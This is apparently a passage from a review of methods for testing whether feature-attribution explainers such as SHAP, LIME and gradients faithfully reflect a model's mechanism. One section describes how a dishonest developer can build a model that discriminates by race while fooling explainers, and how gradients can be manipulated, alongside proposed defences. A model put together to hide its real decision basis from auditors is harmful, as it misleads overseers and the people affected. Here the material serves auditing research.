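Ding and Koehn obtained their second models by distillation, which trains a student to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. Distillation doesn't reliably produce a copy. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how often students choose the same label as their teachers. On handwritten digits, a small network and a student of the same design agreed on over 99% of test images, given enough training examples. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, a larger network and a student of the same design agreed on less than 80%, even with extra computer-generated photos to learn from. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement.

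A student with the same design as its teacher has enough capacity to match it perfectly, since it could have the same weights, but training does not find those weights. In one experiment, a student matched its teacher on only 79% of the photos it was learning from after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes. Stanton and colleagues then started the student at a mixture of the teacher's weights and random ones. When a quarter of the mixture came from the teacher, the student still ended up at a different solution, but at three-eighths, agreement rose to nearly 100%. A tester could use this method to get a very close copy, but only if the student has exactly the same design as the teacher, which rules out a smaller student like Ding and Koehn's.

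High agreement can also be misleading. If one model is right on 95% of inputs and an unrelated model is right on 75%, both are right, and therefore agree, on at least 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained control students to imitate a different teacher. The controls often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Without such a control, most of a reported 85% agreement may come from both models being right.

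Most of these experiments used image classifiers, but Stanton and colleagues also found low agreement when models classified the sentiment of film reviews, and *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that students still fall short of full agreement. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that a language-model student's agreement with its teacher is only weakly related to its performance, so agreement has to be checked directly. A model consistency test should at least leave out the inputs on which teacher and student give different answers.

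### What happens to the circuits

Several researchers have looked inside students to see whether the steps survive when the answers do. A favorite pair is GPT-2, a 12-layer language model from 2019, and DistilGPT-2, a 6-layer student that started from every other layer of GPT-2. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, had both models continue number sequences hidden among other words, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They disabled the models' components one at a time and kept those whose loss lowered performance by at least 20%. They measured performance by the gap between the scores of the right and a wrong next number. The important components included attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another:

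| What the attention head does | Change when disabled: teacher | Change when disabled: student |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated elements | −28% | no such head |
| Detects the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves the numbers to the end of the text | −42% | −73% |
| Looks up the last number in order to continue from it | −35% | −78% |

The student carries out most of the same steps, but it has fewer backups, so it depends much more on each head. It also seems to merge the work of two teacher layers into one. The two models could therefore be said to share an algorithm at the level of broad steps, but not at the level of components.

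Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, studied the same two models on other tasks. In one, the text says that something lasted from, for example, the year 1732 to the year 17__, and the model has to continue with a number above 32. GPT-2 gives such numbers a total probability of 0.855, and DistilGPT-2 0.750. GPT-2 makes the comparison largely in layer 9, which DistilGPT-2 doesn't have. A head in DistilGPT-2's layer 4 attends to the text in almost the same way as a head in GPT-2's layer 9, with an average correlation of 0.945 between their attention patterns. The mechanism appears to have moved to an earlier layer, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge they did not verify the full chain of steps.

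Their other task was to complete sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink. GPT-2 picked the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 35.2%, and the attention heads that do this in GPT-2 had no working counterpart in DistilGPT-2. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as a mechanistic collapse that aggregate performance measures do not show. However, comparing the two models' answers would have shown a large difference, so this is not an example of equal predictions from different mechanisms.

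Haskins and Adams propose an automatic score for how well a student's components match its teacher's. They pair each teacher component with its nearest match in the student. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two components' activity, multiplied by how closely they agree in their relative influence on the task. On the task with John and Mary, the student and teacher scored 0.92 out of 1. But going by the averages that Haskins and Adams report, the teacher favored the right name by about 3.2, while the student favored the wrong one by about 0.5. A score of 0.92 is evidently compatible with opposite answers, so it doesn't prove that the two models share a mechanism.

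Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, deliberately tried to transfer the mechanism from a teacher of 8 billion parameters to a student of 1 billion. The task was to track which object is in which box. They paired heads in the student with heads in the teacher's known circuit and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly each pair responded to a set of texts. Training the student on the teacher's answers alone raised the average similarity only from 0.37 to 0.41. Adding an explicit reward for similarity raised it to 0.71. The student's heads also became more like the teacher's in how much the answer depended on them (a rank correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.27 after training on answers alone).

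This is fairly direct evidence that a student can learn its teacher's answers without learning its method. It also suggests a better way to make second models, in line with Chormai and colleagues' finding that students trained on the teacher's internal activity had more similar heat maps. But this requires already knowing the teacher's circuit, which nobody does for most tasks. Distillation may not be the best source of pairs. Sun and Toneva found that Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters use the same mechanism to complete the sentences about John and Mary, though neither is a student of the other.

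### Pruned and rounded networks

Compressing a network without training a new one seems safer. Quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) leaves the design and the order of the calculations unchanged and moves every weight only slightly. Among changes that do alter the function, it has one of the better claims to preserve the algorithm. Rabbi and colleagues tested not only LIME on their quantized image classifiers but also Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from the activity of a late layer, weighted by gradients. The correlations with the original 32-bit network were:

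| Network | LIME, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.975 |
| VGG19 | 0.963 | 0.982 | 0.831 | 0.958 |
| ResNet18 | 0.825 | 0.878 | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.384 | 0.811 | 0.284 | 0.748 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.228 | 0.670 | 0.109 | 0.593 |

Rabbi and colleagues conclude that stable accuracy does not ensure stable reasoning. For MobileNetV2 at 8 bits, though, the reasoning seems to have changed modestly when judged by Grad-CAM and a great deal when judged by LIME. Both explainers were applied to the same two versions of the network, so at least part of this gap must come from the explainers. This doesn't show that LIME is less faithful, because coarse, smooth maps correlate more easily than detailed ones. LIME's random sampling could also contribute to the gap, as could images on which the two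 versions gave different answers.

In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) restricted one comparison to correct predictions. They compressed an image classifier by distillation and by pruning, which removes connections or whole groups of units. The peak of the Grad-CAM heat map lay inside the object's outline 80.2% of the time in the original network, about 75% after pruning, and 67.3% after distillation. This measure compares heat maps with where people see the object, so it is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

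Park and colleagues take the changed maps as a sign that the small network had started using shortcuts. Ding and Koehn would treat the same change as evidence against the explainer. Both interpretations need independent evidence about the mechanism.

As a remedy, Park and colleagues train the compressed network to reproduce the original's heat maps, which brings the distilled network back up to 79.1%. This may well be useful in a product, but if a tester then used the two networks to judge Grad-CAM, it would pass because the developers had trained the compressed network to produce matching heat maps.

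### Models built to mislead an explainer

A dishonest developer can exploit the difference between real inputs and the altered inputs an explainer uses. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed how to do this with LIME and SHAP. They trained a detector to recognize the explainers' altered inputs, which often look unlike real data. They then built a model that used race for real records and a harmless feature for altered ones. The model discriminated against real people, while the explanations tended to attribute its decisions to the harmless feature.

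A miniature version needs three features that are 0 or 1. Let r₁ and r₂ be two records of an applicant's race, which always match in real data, and let u be something harmless. The model returns r₁ if r₁ = r₂, and u otherwise. Every real decision therefore depends on race alone. For the input (1, 1, 1), with 0 standing for a missing feature, an honest version of the same policy that always returns r₁ would get different scores:

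| Explainer | Honest model (r₁, r₂, u) | Disguised model (r₁, r₂, u) |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| SHAP | (1, 0, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

Erasure misses race completely. Removing either record creates a mismatch, so the model switches to u, which is also 1, and the output stays the same. SHAP gives u a third of the credit for the decision, although u did not affect it.

Anders and colleagues, also in 2020, manipulated gradients in a similar way, by adding a term to the model that is zero wherever there are data but steep in directions that lead away from the data. If every applicant's two incomes match, the model x₁ can become x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂). The added term is zero for every real applicant, yet the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (1 + c, −c). The developer can choose any value of c, and c = 100 gives a gradient of (101, −100). They also proposed a defense, which is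 to project the gradient onto the directions in which the data vary. For matching incomes, this again gives (1/2, 1/2), whatever the value of c.

On the realistic-inputs account, the honest and the disguised model share a mechanism, so the explainers' differing scores are wrong. On the all-inputs account, the models are different functions and their scores need not agree. The gradient (101, −100) is then correct, because raising the first income alone would have that effect, and the fault lies with anyone who presents it as a description of how the model treats actual applicants.

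The algorithm account doesn't require the two models' scores to agree either, because the disguised model contains an extra check. But it still gives a reason to reject SHAP's scores for that model. For a real applicant, the program compares the two records and returns one of them without using u. A list that credits u is wrong about these steps, even if a consistency test cannot detect the error.

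These cases are the best argument for the realistic-inputs account. The all-inputs account still seems the better default for a developer debugging a model that nobody has tampered with. An auditor with reason to distrust the developer should ask which features change decisions about people who could exist, and use an explainer that evaluates the model only on inputs describing such people. Conditional Shapley values, for example, give u a score of zero in the miniature if u is unrelated to race.

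### Models that are equally accurate

The easiest way to get a second model is to train another one on the same data and check that it is about as accurate. The 16 house-price models and 27 wine models that Spieker and colleagues kept from 85 candidates per data set, all with an error within 15% of the best, are sets of this kind. The house-price models all used boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, while the wine models included both boosting and other tree methods. The table gives the percentage of violations for all five relations that Spieker and colleagues checked, using 50 test inputs:

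| Expected relation | Houses: SHAP | Houses: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature moves the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6 | 6 | 26 | 20 |
| If two models have the same top feature, shifting it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| If two models have different top features, their sensitivities differ to match | 76 | 72 | 66 | too few pairs |
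| Shifting a feature with a score near zero has no meaningful effect | 33 | 30 | 28 | 26 |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51 | 33 | 70 | 69 |

The third relation is the most relevant to model consistency. When SHAP ranks income highest for one model and location highest for another, the models should respond differently to income and location. Spieker and colleagues did not find this expected difference in 66% to 76% of the pairs they could test. They suggest that many differences between explanations come from the explainer rather than the models.

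The percentages are weaker evidence against the explainers than they seem, because the relation applied only to the 3% to 12% of pairs whose top features differed. The relation also sets a condition for each model in a pair. If each model independently had a 50% chance of meeting its condition, 75% of pairs would fail, and Spieker and colleagues place their results near the random baseline. The choice of top feature therefore carried little information about sensitivity in these pairs, but the results do not show that the explainers were worse than chance.

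An accurate explainer can also violate the relation. One of Spieker and colleagues' two versions of it requires each model's prediction to change more when its own top feature is shifted than when the other model's top feature is. Suppose a linear model has weights 1 and 2, and an input's features are 3 and 1 above their averages. SHAP correctly scores the features 3 and 2, because these are their contributions compared with an average input. But the relation tests the response to a shift, and shifting the second feature changes the prediction twice as much as shifting the first by the same amount.

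On the wine data, LIME gave two models different top features in under 1% of cases, which makes it look more consistent than SHAP in this respect. The models may really rely on the same feature, or LIME's simple approximation may hide the differences between them. Spieker and colleagues rightly leave this open, since an explainer that ignored the models would be even more consistent.

The main limitation of using such models for a consistency test is that they can have nearly equal error and still make very different predictions. Two classifiers that are both right 90% of the time can disagree on 20% of inputs if they make their mistakes on different inputs. For the house prices, the best model had a mean squared error of 0.200, so the cutoff was 0.230. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.45 and 0.48. If one model predicts too high where the other predicts too low, their predictions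 can differ by 0.93, about twice the typical error of either model.

Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence that two models use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva's permutation networks were highly accurate whether they sorted the numbers or counted them. A set of equally accurate models can still be a good source of pairs. A tester could compare the models' predictions on each input, keep the pairs whose predictions nearly match, and then apply a test like Sun and Toneva's to their internal activity before running any explainer.

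## Checking that the scores change when the mechanism does, and grading the result

An explainer that scores the nth word of a text 1/n, whatever the model does, gets a perfect correlation in both of Ding and Koehn's consistency tests, as do the position scores 1, 2, 3 and so on. None of the real explainers they tested came close to a perfect correlation. The 1/n explainer would also pass some of their plausibility cases. In "the consultant that loves the parents", it gives "consultant" 1/2 and "parents" 1/6, which is the right order if the model predicts a singular verb.

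A consistency test only penalises changes in the scores, so it needs to be paired with a second test, in which the tester deliberately changes the mechanism and checks that the scores change too. The 1/n explainer fails every test of this second kind. The tester can change the mechanism crudely, by destroying what the network has learned, or precisely, by training the network to use a known shortcut.

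### Randomising a network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers and compared the heat maps before and after. They started at the output layer and worked back towards the input until nothing the network had learned was left. For Inception v3, a large photo classifier, this took 17 steps. In another version of the test, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others as trained.

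Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Adebayo and colleagues compare it to an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model. Like the 1/n explainer, an edge detector is useless as an explanation, but this is harder to recognise because edges usually outline the object.

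They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them, so nothing it learned could reflect the real relation between images and labels. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of the properly trained network, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the handwritten digit.

The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the tester keeps the signs of the scores. Gradient times input, a simpler explainer, shows why. Suppose an image has four background pixels with value 0 and four pixels of a pen stroke with value 1. The gradients at the stroke are (1, −1, 1, −1) before randomisation and (1, 1, −1, −1) after it, and the background scores zero both times. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0, but without the signs it is 1, because only the shape of the stroke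 remains. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern for both explainers on Inception v3. The rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but a bird in the photo remained recognisable in the heat map.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that Sundararajan and Taly used the signed result to argue that Integrated Gradients passes. This seems right, because the scores are supposed to divide up the change in output, and without their signs they no longer add up to it.

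### Why faithful scores may survive

Binder and colleagues accept that scores should depend on the weights but object to ranking explainers by how much their maps change. Their simplest objection is that an explainer returning fresh random numbers every time would rank highly, because its correlation after randomisation is near zero. They prove a similar result for SSIM, a common measure of how alike two images look. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an unfair advantage. A consistency test would expose random scores immediately, but it would reward scores that stay the same whatever the weights, a fault that the randomisation test catches.

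Their other objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the output can't depend on it whatever the weights above them are, and a faithful explainer should give the grass a score of zero before and after. Strong signals also tend to survive randomisation. Suppose one group of units is five times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed into a neuron with random weights. When the more active group contributes positively, the less active group contributes more only about 6% of the time. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activity past a layer. In ResNet-34, one such network, randomising a single layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the original ones, so the explanations should have stayed similar too.

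Randomisation and erasure tests can also produce opposite results. Guided Backpropagation does poorly when Binder and colleagues randomise the network's weights, but it beats gradients and Integrated Gradients when they cover the highest-scored regions with patches from a blurred copy of the image. Binder and colleagues take this as evidence against ranking explainers by randomisation. But blurring removes edges, so an explainer that highlights edges could do well on the erasure test even if it ignored the network.

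The result also depends on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, put a shape and a digit in each image and trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. When an image contains only one object, any explainer that highlights objects will produce similar maps for a trained and a random network. With two objects, the maps highlighted the one that determined the label and differed visibly from the random network's. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this version, so Guided Backpropagation does not fail on every task. Its failure on the original task is still real, because it returned nearly the same map there for two very different functions.

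Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. In Smooth MPRT, they average each explainer's scores over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, so that noise counts for less. This mainly hurt gradient-based explainers, although it reduced the largest gap between explainers only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another. Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It sorts the scores e into bins, calculates the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much it rises when all the weights are random:

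rise = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

where ê are the scores for the random network. If 12 of 16 pixels fall into one bin and 4 into another, the entropy is 0.56. If randomisation spreads them evenly over four bins, it becomes 1.39, a rise of 147%. The 1/n explainer gets a rise of zero because its scores do not change, and random scores get a rise near zero because their entropy is as high before as after. This is a clear improvement. However, entropy depends only on how the scores are distributed, so an explainer could assign the right scores to the wrong pixels and get the same result. None of the ten explainers that Hedström and colleagues tested was best on every task.

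Binder and colleagues advise using randomisation as a yes-or-no check for whether the scores depend on the weights at all. Researchers sometimes conclude more from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low correlations after randomisation and says they suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The low correlations show that the maps depend on the weights, but maps that depend on the weights can still highlight the wrong regions.

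### Planting a known shortcut

Testing whether the scores identify the right features requires a model whose important features are known. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) create such models by adding artificial words to text data sets. In the simplest version, one new word always marks a positive text and another always marks a negative one. In a harder version, these words determine the label only if a third new word is also present. In the hardest, both marker words appear and their order determines the label. The altered texts enlarge each data set by 20%, and the rest stays mostly unchanged.

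Bastings and colleagues checked that their models had learned the shortcut before testing any explainer. On texts whose labels follow the shortcut, models trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average. Results were very similar on test texts where the shortcut contradicted the original label, so the models are unlikely to have relied mainly on the rest of the text.

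The measure is precision: if the shortcut has k words, what share of them are among the k highest-scored words? These are the results for short film reviews:

| Explainer | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, size only | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
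| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The reviews average 20 words, so random scores would find a single planted word about 5% of the time. The 1/n explainer would do no better because it always picks the first word, and the planted word can be anywhere.

The size of the gradient is the best explainer for BERT but the worst for the LSTM on both two-word shortcuts. How the score is calculated matters as much as which explainer is used. The gradient for a word is a vector, and researchers reduce it to one number in different ways. Using the vector's length (its norm) gives 0.99 for a single word in BERT, while averaging its entries gives about 0.42. Gradient times input, which Ding and Koehn used as their vanilla gradient, does well on the LSTM but finds the single planted word in BERT only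 29% of the time.

The results for the ordered pair are harder to interpret. Both words appear in every test text, so a model could get every label right by finding whichever comes first and ignoring the other. Bastings and colleagues discourage this shortcut by also planting single marker words in texts where they don't affect the label, but the accuracy check does not rule the shortcut out. If a model used only the first word, an explainer that found only that word would be right but would get a precision of 0.5.

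The same doubt applies to earlier tests with planted features in images. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built pairs of models and inputs for which they expected to know which features mattered more. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a model trained to recognise backgrounds could rely on the background alone, even if an object in the foreground also predicted the label. They found a similar problem in a data set where the background perfectly predicted whether a photo showed a dog or a bird. A model could be highly accurate using either the background or the animal, so high accuracy did not show which it had used.

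Zhou and colleagues remove this alternative by making the original features useless. They took photos of two similar bird species, reassigned the labels at random, and then altered every photo with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A model that ignores the alteration can only guess, and has practically no chance of getting at least 95% of 200 test photos right. Of 100 models, 70 exceeded 95%, so these must have used the alteration.

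Nearly all the importance should then fall inside the altered region. The best explainer, SHAP, put 69% of it there on average, but the region covered 40% of the photo, so a random map would have scored 40%. SHAP's score was just under halfway between that and a perfect 100%. The altered region has to include every place an alteration could have appeared, because a model can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence.

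### How closely a planted mechanism resembles a learned one

Some learned shortcuts look much like the planted ones. Bastings and colleagues mention BERT classifiers that largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". As with the planted shortcuts, a few words determine the answer, but only when they appear together and in the right order.

But planted shortcuts are unusually simple. The marker words occur nowhere else in the language and predict the label perfectly, whereas ordinary sentiment depends on many words, each of which is weak evidence and changes its meaning with context. Zhou and colleagues' models are even less like ordinary ones, because random labels leave them nothing but the shortcut to learn. If an explainer misses a planted word, it has failed an easy task, which is good evidence against using it to look for shortcuts in that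 kind of model. Finding the word is weaker evidence in the explainer's favor. On the LSTM, the precision of gradient times input fell from 1.00 for one word to 0.76 when the shortcut needed a second word, and to 0.35 on longer reviews. If one more word can make this much difference, success with a planted word is weak evidence of how well the explainer handles irony.

A planted shortcut also shows only which words matter. Bastings and colleagues note that importance scores do not show a model's logic or how features interact. If an explainer ranks both words of an ordered pair at the top, it has found the right evidence, but its scores do not show that the order matters.

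### Testing the measures

Planting a shortcut requires retraining, so people often grade explainers with erasure measures instead. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, tested six of these measures because they had found them contradicting one another. They define a measure's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

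D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

Nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, so they compare explanations from real explainers with random scores and assume that the real ones are nearly always better. For each model and data set, they used 8,000 such pairs. These are the averages over three data sets:

| Measure | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Model runs per text |
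|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (correlation as words return in order of importance) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of scores with the effects of single deletions | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words deleted before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

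Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also take little compute. The 8.1% figure is far below the 50% expected from a coin toss, mainly because of ties. Deleting one word rarely changes the label, so both explanations usually get the same score.

Even the best measure ranks random scores at least as high as the explanation's own scores in almost a quarter of cases. It is therefore weak evidence about any single explanation, although an average over many texts can still be useful. Zhao and Aletras found a much lower rate for ordinary comprehensiveness, so the result also depends on the set-up.

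The assumption that real explanations are better than random ones is mostly reasonable, but it can fail. In Bastings and colleagues' experiments, one version of Integrated Gradients found the ordered pair in BERT with a precision of 0.10, about the same as random scores. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because two of the explainers that Chan and colleagues used, LIME and word omission, score words by removing them, and measures based on removal will tend to favor them. People usually want these measures to distinguish between two explainers, which is harder than distinguishing an explainer from noise.

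Tomsett and colleagues (2020) borrowed the idea of reliability from psychological testing. A reliable measure should rank explainers in much the same order from one image to the next. They found that measures for heat maps can be unreliable, so a ranking based on them may not be trustworthy. For explanations in words, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a better control than random explanations. They edit a model so that they have reason to know which of two explanations fits it, then check whether a measure scores that one higher. As with a planted shortcut, the edit must have worked as intended. The test is much harder than spotting random scores because both explanations can be fluent and sensible.

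### Comparing SHAP scores with steering

A tester can also intervene inside a model and compare the results with the scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this for GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the activity of one layer into a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. They trained a linear classifier to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and used SHAP to score each feature's importance to the classifier. Then they steered GPT-2 by increasing one feature at a time, and measured how much this changed how likely "wonderful" was, relative to "awful", as the next word.

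Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of the steering effects. The correlation for direction was −0.054. The classifier's raw weights predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.410. In a non-linear version of the experiment, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed moderately to strongly with one another but still predicted the effects poorly. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore conclude that agreement between explainers cannot replace interventions.

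That conclusion is sound, but the low correlations are weak evidence that SHAP is unfaithful. The scores explain the classifier, while the steering effects were measured in GPT-2, which may not use the features in the same way. The scores are correct about the classifier because it is linear, and each SHAP score is the feature's weight times the feature's value minus its background average.

The averaging also makes the sign of each feature's average score close to random. Xie and Al-Moubayed average each feature's signed scores over 2,000 reviews, which gives the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in those reviews and its mean in 100 background reviews. Both samples come from the same data set, so this difference is mostly sampling error. The directional correlation should therefore be near zero whatever GPT-2 does. Scores for individual reviews don't have this problem,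 and they did predict direction better than the averages.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also added a clause with a sentiment word to neutral sentences and used the scores to pick out the internal features whose activity had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP reached 0.792. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, it reached only 0.520. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 70% of the additions and 77% of the deletions, so the effects themselves were measured imperfectly.

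### Reporting a degree of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed two ways to grade faithfulness. One is by model and task, because an explainer might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. The other is by region of the input space, such as a neighborhood of similar inputs or a single input.

The contrast between BERT and the LSTM is good evidence for grading by model and task, and there is more in a study of tabular data. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME, SHAP and feature removal on 32 data sets and found that the quality of explanations seemed to depend mainly on the data set. Quality did not differ consistently between inputs that every model classified correctly and inputs that every model got wrong, so a correct prediction does not reliably indicate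 a faithful explanation. Length may be a better way to divide the inputs, since most of Bastings and colleagues' explainers did worse on longer texts.

A useful report would include at least the following. Suppose a tester plants a single word in 200 film reviews of 20 words each, and the explainer ranks it first in 58 of them:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and task | BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews |
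| Region of input | reviews of about 20 words |
| Claim | the highest-scored word is the one that determines the label |
| Account of the mechanism | the function on realistic inputs, counting reviews with planted words as realistic |
| Result | 29% |
| 95% interval | 23% to 35% |
| Random baseline | 5% |

This explainer scores 0.29 against a random baseline of 0.05. That is much better than chance but only about a quarter of the distance from random to perfect, since (0.29 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.25. The high violation rates that Spieker and colleagues found look much less damning when compared with their random baseline. For a consistency test, the tester should report the correlation that random scores get.

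The interval has to reflect the number of independent cases. Ding and Koehn's Syneval comparison has 6,256 pairs of sentences but only 24 templates. If the average correlation varied between templates with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval would extend about 0.08 either way. Treating every pair as independent, with the same standard deviation, would shrink this to 0.005. For Xie and Al-Moubayed's correlation of 0.256, the interval is roughly 0.08 to 0.42. An interval over test cases also omits variation between training runs. Bastings and colleagues tested only one trained model for each setting, so retraining might change their figures by more than such an interval would indicate.

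Smaller regions make a report more relevant to a particular input but also less certain. With 50 reviews instead of 200, the interval in the example would widen to about 16% to 42%. The tester should choose the regions before seeing the results, because dividing the data in enough ways will eventually turn up a region where the explainer does well by luck.

### Passing one test, both or neither

Explainers can pass or fail the consistency test and its companion independently. In this table, passing the companion means that the scores changed when the mechanism did:

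| Consistency test | Companion | Example | What the tester may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | 1/n scores | do not use the scores to learn about the model |
| fails | passes | fresh random scores | do not rely on a single list of scores until the cause is clear |
| fails | fails | scoring words by their length | reject the explainer |
| passes | passes | position scores that reverse when the model changes | the explainer remains a candidate for this model and task |

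An explainer's consistency does not count in its favour if it fails the companion test. Before rejecting the explainer, the tester should make sure that the change to the model would have forced faithful scores to change. Randomising only the top layers is not enough to ensure this, as Binder and colleagues showed, but randomising every weight or planting a strong shortcut usually is.

The opposite result, inconsistent scores that do respond to the mechanism, can occur because the explainer is noisy or because the supposedly harmless change altered the mechanism. Running the explainer twice on the same input, as with LIME, helps to distinguish these causes. If the two runs agree, the tester should check whether the predictions stayed the same and try a change with a stronger justification, such as a constant shift with a matching correction to the model.

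Scoring each word by its length fails the input test because "woman" is longer than "nun", and it fails the companion test because the scores don't depend on the model. If a real explainer fails both tests, a change in the mechanism could explain why its scores are inconsistent, but not why they fail to change when the mechanism is deliberately changed.

Passing both tests is evidence of faithfulness. Suppose that half of all unfaithful explainers pass the consistency test, a fifth of those also pass the companion test, and faithful explainers always pass both. Passing the consistency test alone then doubles the odds that an explainer is faithful, while passing both multiplies them by ten. How much the companion test adds depends on its design. For example, an explainer with all its signs reversed passes a randomisation test as easily as the original, but fails a planted-shortcut test because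 it ranks the planted word last.

Even scores that pass both tests may not answer the user's question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for complete and linear explainers, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two models can behave identically near an input and still get different scores. For example, let f(x) = x everywhere, and let g(x) = x for x ≥ 1 and 3x − 2 for x < 1. At x = 2, both functions respond identically to any small change. With a baseline of 0, f gets a score of 2 and g gets 4, because g(0) = −2. If a tester changed f into g, the new score would correctly reflect the change in the function, but a user who only wanted to know the effect of a small change to the input should get the same answer for both.
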